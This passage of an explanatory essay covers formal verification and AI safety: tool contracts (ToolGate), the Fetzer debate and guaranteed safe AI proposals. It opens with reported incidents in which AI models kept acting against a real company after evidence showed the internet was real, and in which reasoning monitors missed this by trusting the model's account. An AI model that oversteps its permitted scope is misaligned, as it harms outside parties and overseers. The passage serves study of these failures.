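In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which appeared to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September, it reported a fourth incident and revised that explanation after a closer study, concluding that the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real. One model stopped once it recognized that the internet was real, but it continued on most reruns. Another recognized that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

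The precondition would have been easy to check. Anthropic writes that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Monitoring the models' written reasoning was less dependable, because a monitor that relies on a model's own account can repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic tested newer monitors of this kind on the records, and they would have missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

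### Contracts for a language model's tools

Language models act on the world through tools, which are programs that search the web, read files or change a database. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach a precondition and a postcondition to each tool. Their system keeps a record of facts that it treats as established, such as the city in a user's question. When the model asks for a tool, the system does the following:

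1. It finds suitable tools and excludes those whose preconditions the record does not satisfy.
2. It runs one of the remaining tools.
3. It checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result passes, the system adds it to the record. Otherwise, it discards the result, leaves the record unchanged and tries another tool.

In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The precondition requires the record to contain a location. The first tool returns a temperature of 72 and the word "sunny", but the postcondition also requires humidity, so the system rejects the result. A second tool returns all three values.

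Liu and colleagues tested the system on two large collections of tasks. In MCP-Universe, which connects models to running services for tasks such as planning routes and analyzing finances, the checks rejected 29.4% of tool calls, 17.6% for failing preconditions and 11.8% for failing postconditions. The most common reason was an invented value, such as the identifier of a file that did not exist. In another 6.3% of calls, the tool returned an empty result, often while reporting success.

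Removing the checks shows how much they contribute. These are the average success rates with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on three types of MCP-Universe task:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% |
| No preconditions | 52.5% |
| No postconditions | 46.2% |
| Neither check | 37.6% |

The best competing method solved 51.5%, so the conditions make a language model more reliable at these tasks, though not necessarily safe.

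In Hoare logic, a proof establishes the postcondition before the program runs. ToolGate tests it after the tool has acted. Testing this late is harmless for a weather report, but if a tool deletes the wrong file, rejecting its result does not restore the file. Suppose the robot's designer treats env as a tool and gives it the postcondition "s′ is not 0". In World B, the robot steps right from cell 1 and falls. The system rejects the result and keeps its old record, which now wrongly places the robot in cell 1.

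ToolGate's safety theorem states that if all the contracts are sound and the initial record is consistent, every run is safe and the record stays consistent. A run is safe if every result the system accepts satisfies its postcondition and enters the record. The theorem follows almost directly from the rule for accepting results, and it does not cover a tool's effects on the outside world.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an accepted result is true. The weather contract only requires the temperature to be a number, so a temperature of 72 passes on a freezing day. Someone has to write a contract for every tool and decide how much it should check, and the larger of the two test collections has more than 16,000 tools.

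### What a proof can claim about a machine

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that verification cannot guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He reasoned that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects. Knowledge of such a system, he argued, depends on experience and is never certain.

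Fetzer's main target was Hoare's claim that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be found from its text. In an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's version of verification a straw man. They wrote that the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that many technical papers carefully set out the limits of proofs. Fetzer replied that his target was Hoare's own account, so it was a straw man only if Hoare's position was one. He objected to pursuing verification in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform, but he had not called it useless.

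Apart from the insults, the two sides disagree mostly about what verification had claimed to do. Other replies addressed the size of the gap between physical devices and their mathematical models. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports the answer of Bevier, Smith and Young, who regarded verification as a physical science that makes highly accurate predictions. They conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but argued that the difference is too small to matter much, and that if it ruled out useful mathematics, it would rule out physics as well.

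Barwise compares verification with other applied mathematics, where a theorem about a model applies to the real thing to the extent that the model fits it. There is usually no way to prove that it fits. Barwise uses the name "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of forgetting that the model and the real thing are different. He considers the models of computers better than average because people built computers and understand well how they work.

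That defense is weaker for a robot's surroundings, because nobody designed the floor of cell 1 to match the line for env in World A.

One of Fetzer's examples, a missile whose software could change during flight, resembles a learning program. One could verify such software only by proving each new program correct as it was created. REVEL does something similar when it proves each new backup policy safe before using it. But the proof uses a handwritten model of the environment, and Fetzer's objection applies to that model.

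### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The dispute resumed in 2024, this time over far more powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than show that harm is impossible.

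A corridor shield has all three components: the line for env, the safe set and the proof of the invariant. Providing these for an AI system that deals with people, companies and living things is much harder. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, that nobody has adequate models of the situations in which AI could do the most harm, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

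Robust shields from 2026 that use intervals for unknown probabilities show that a world model can account for uncertainty in its probabilities and still yield a proved limit on risk, but the experiments covered only a few small simulated tasks. ToolGate, also from 2026, handles much richer environments, but it replaces the proof with tests of each result. No system in this literature combines a proved guarantee with an environment as open as the internet.

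The best argument for proofs is that they require their authors to write down many of the assumptions that every safety case depends on. An engineer who trusts a car after a million kilometers of test drives assumes that future roads will resemble the test roads, but may never say in what respect. The proof for the braking car uses a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds. An engineer can measure both, and a model monitor can compare them with what happens on the road.

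In their study of verified systems, Fonseca and colleagues could test the network and disk code separately because the verified parts relied on definite properties of that code. Their tools duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes and return false errors, and also check the specifications and the verifier. Together, the tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

One of the three bugs they miss was in code that Verdi generated from a verified program. This code lists the requests another server needs to catch up, calling itself once for each entry. If the other server is more than 500,000 requests behind, the code runs out of memory and crashes. Memory use was not part of the proof, so there was no written assumption about it to test.
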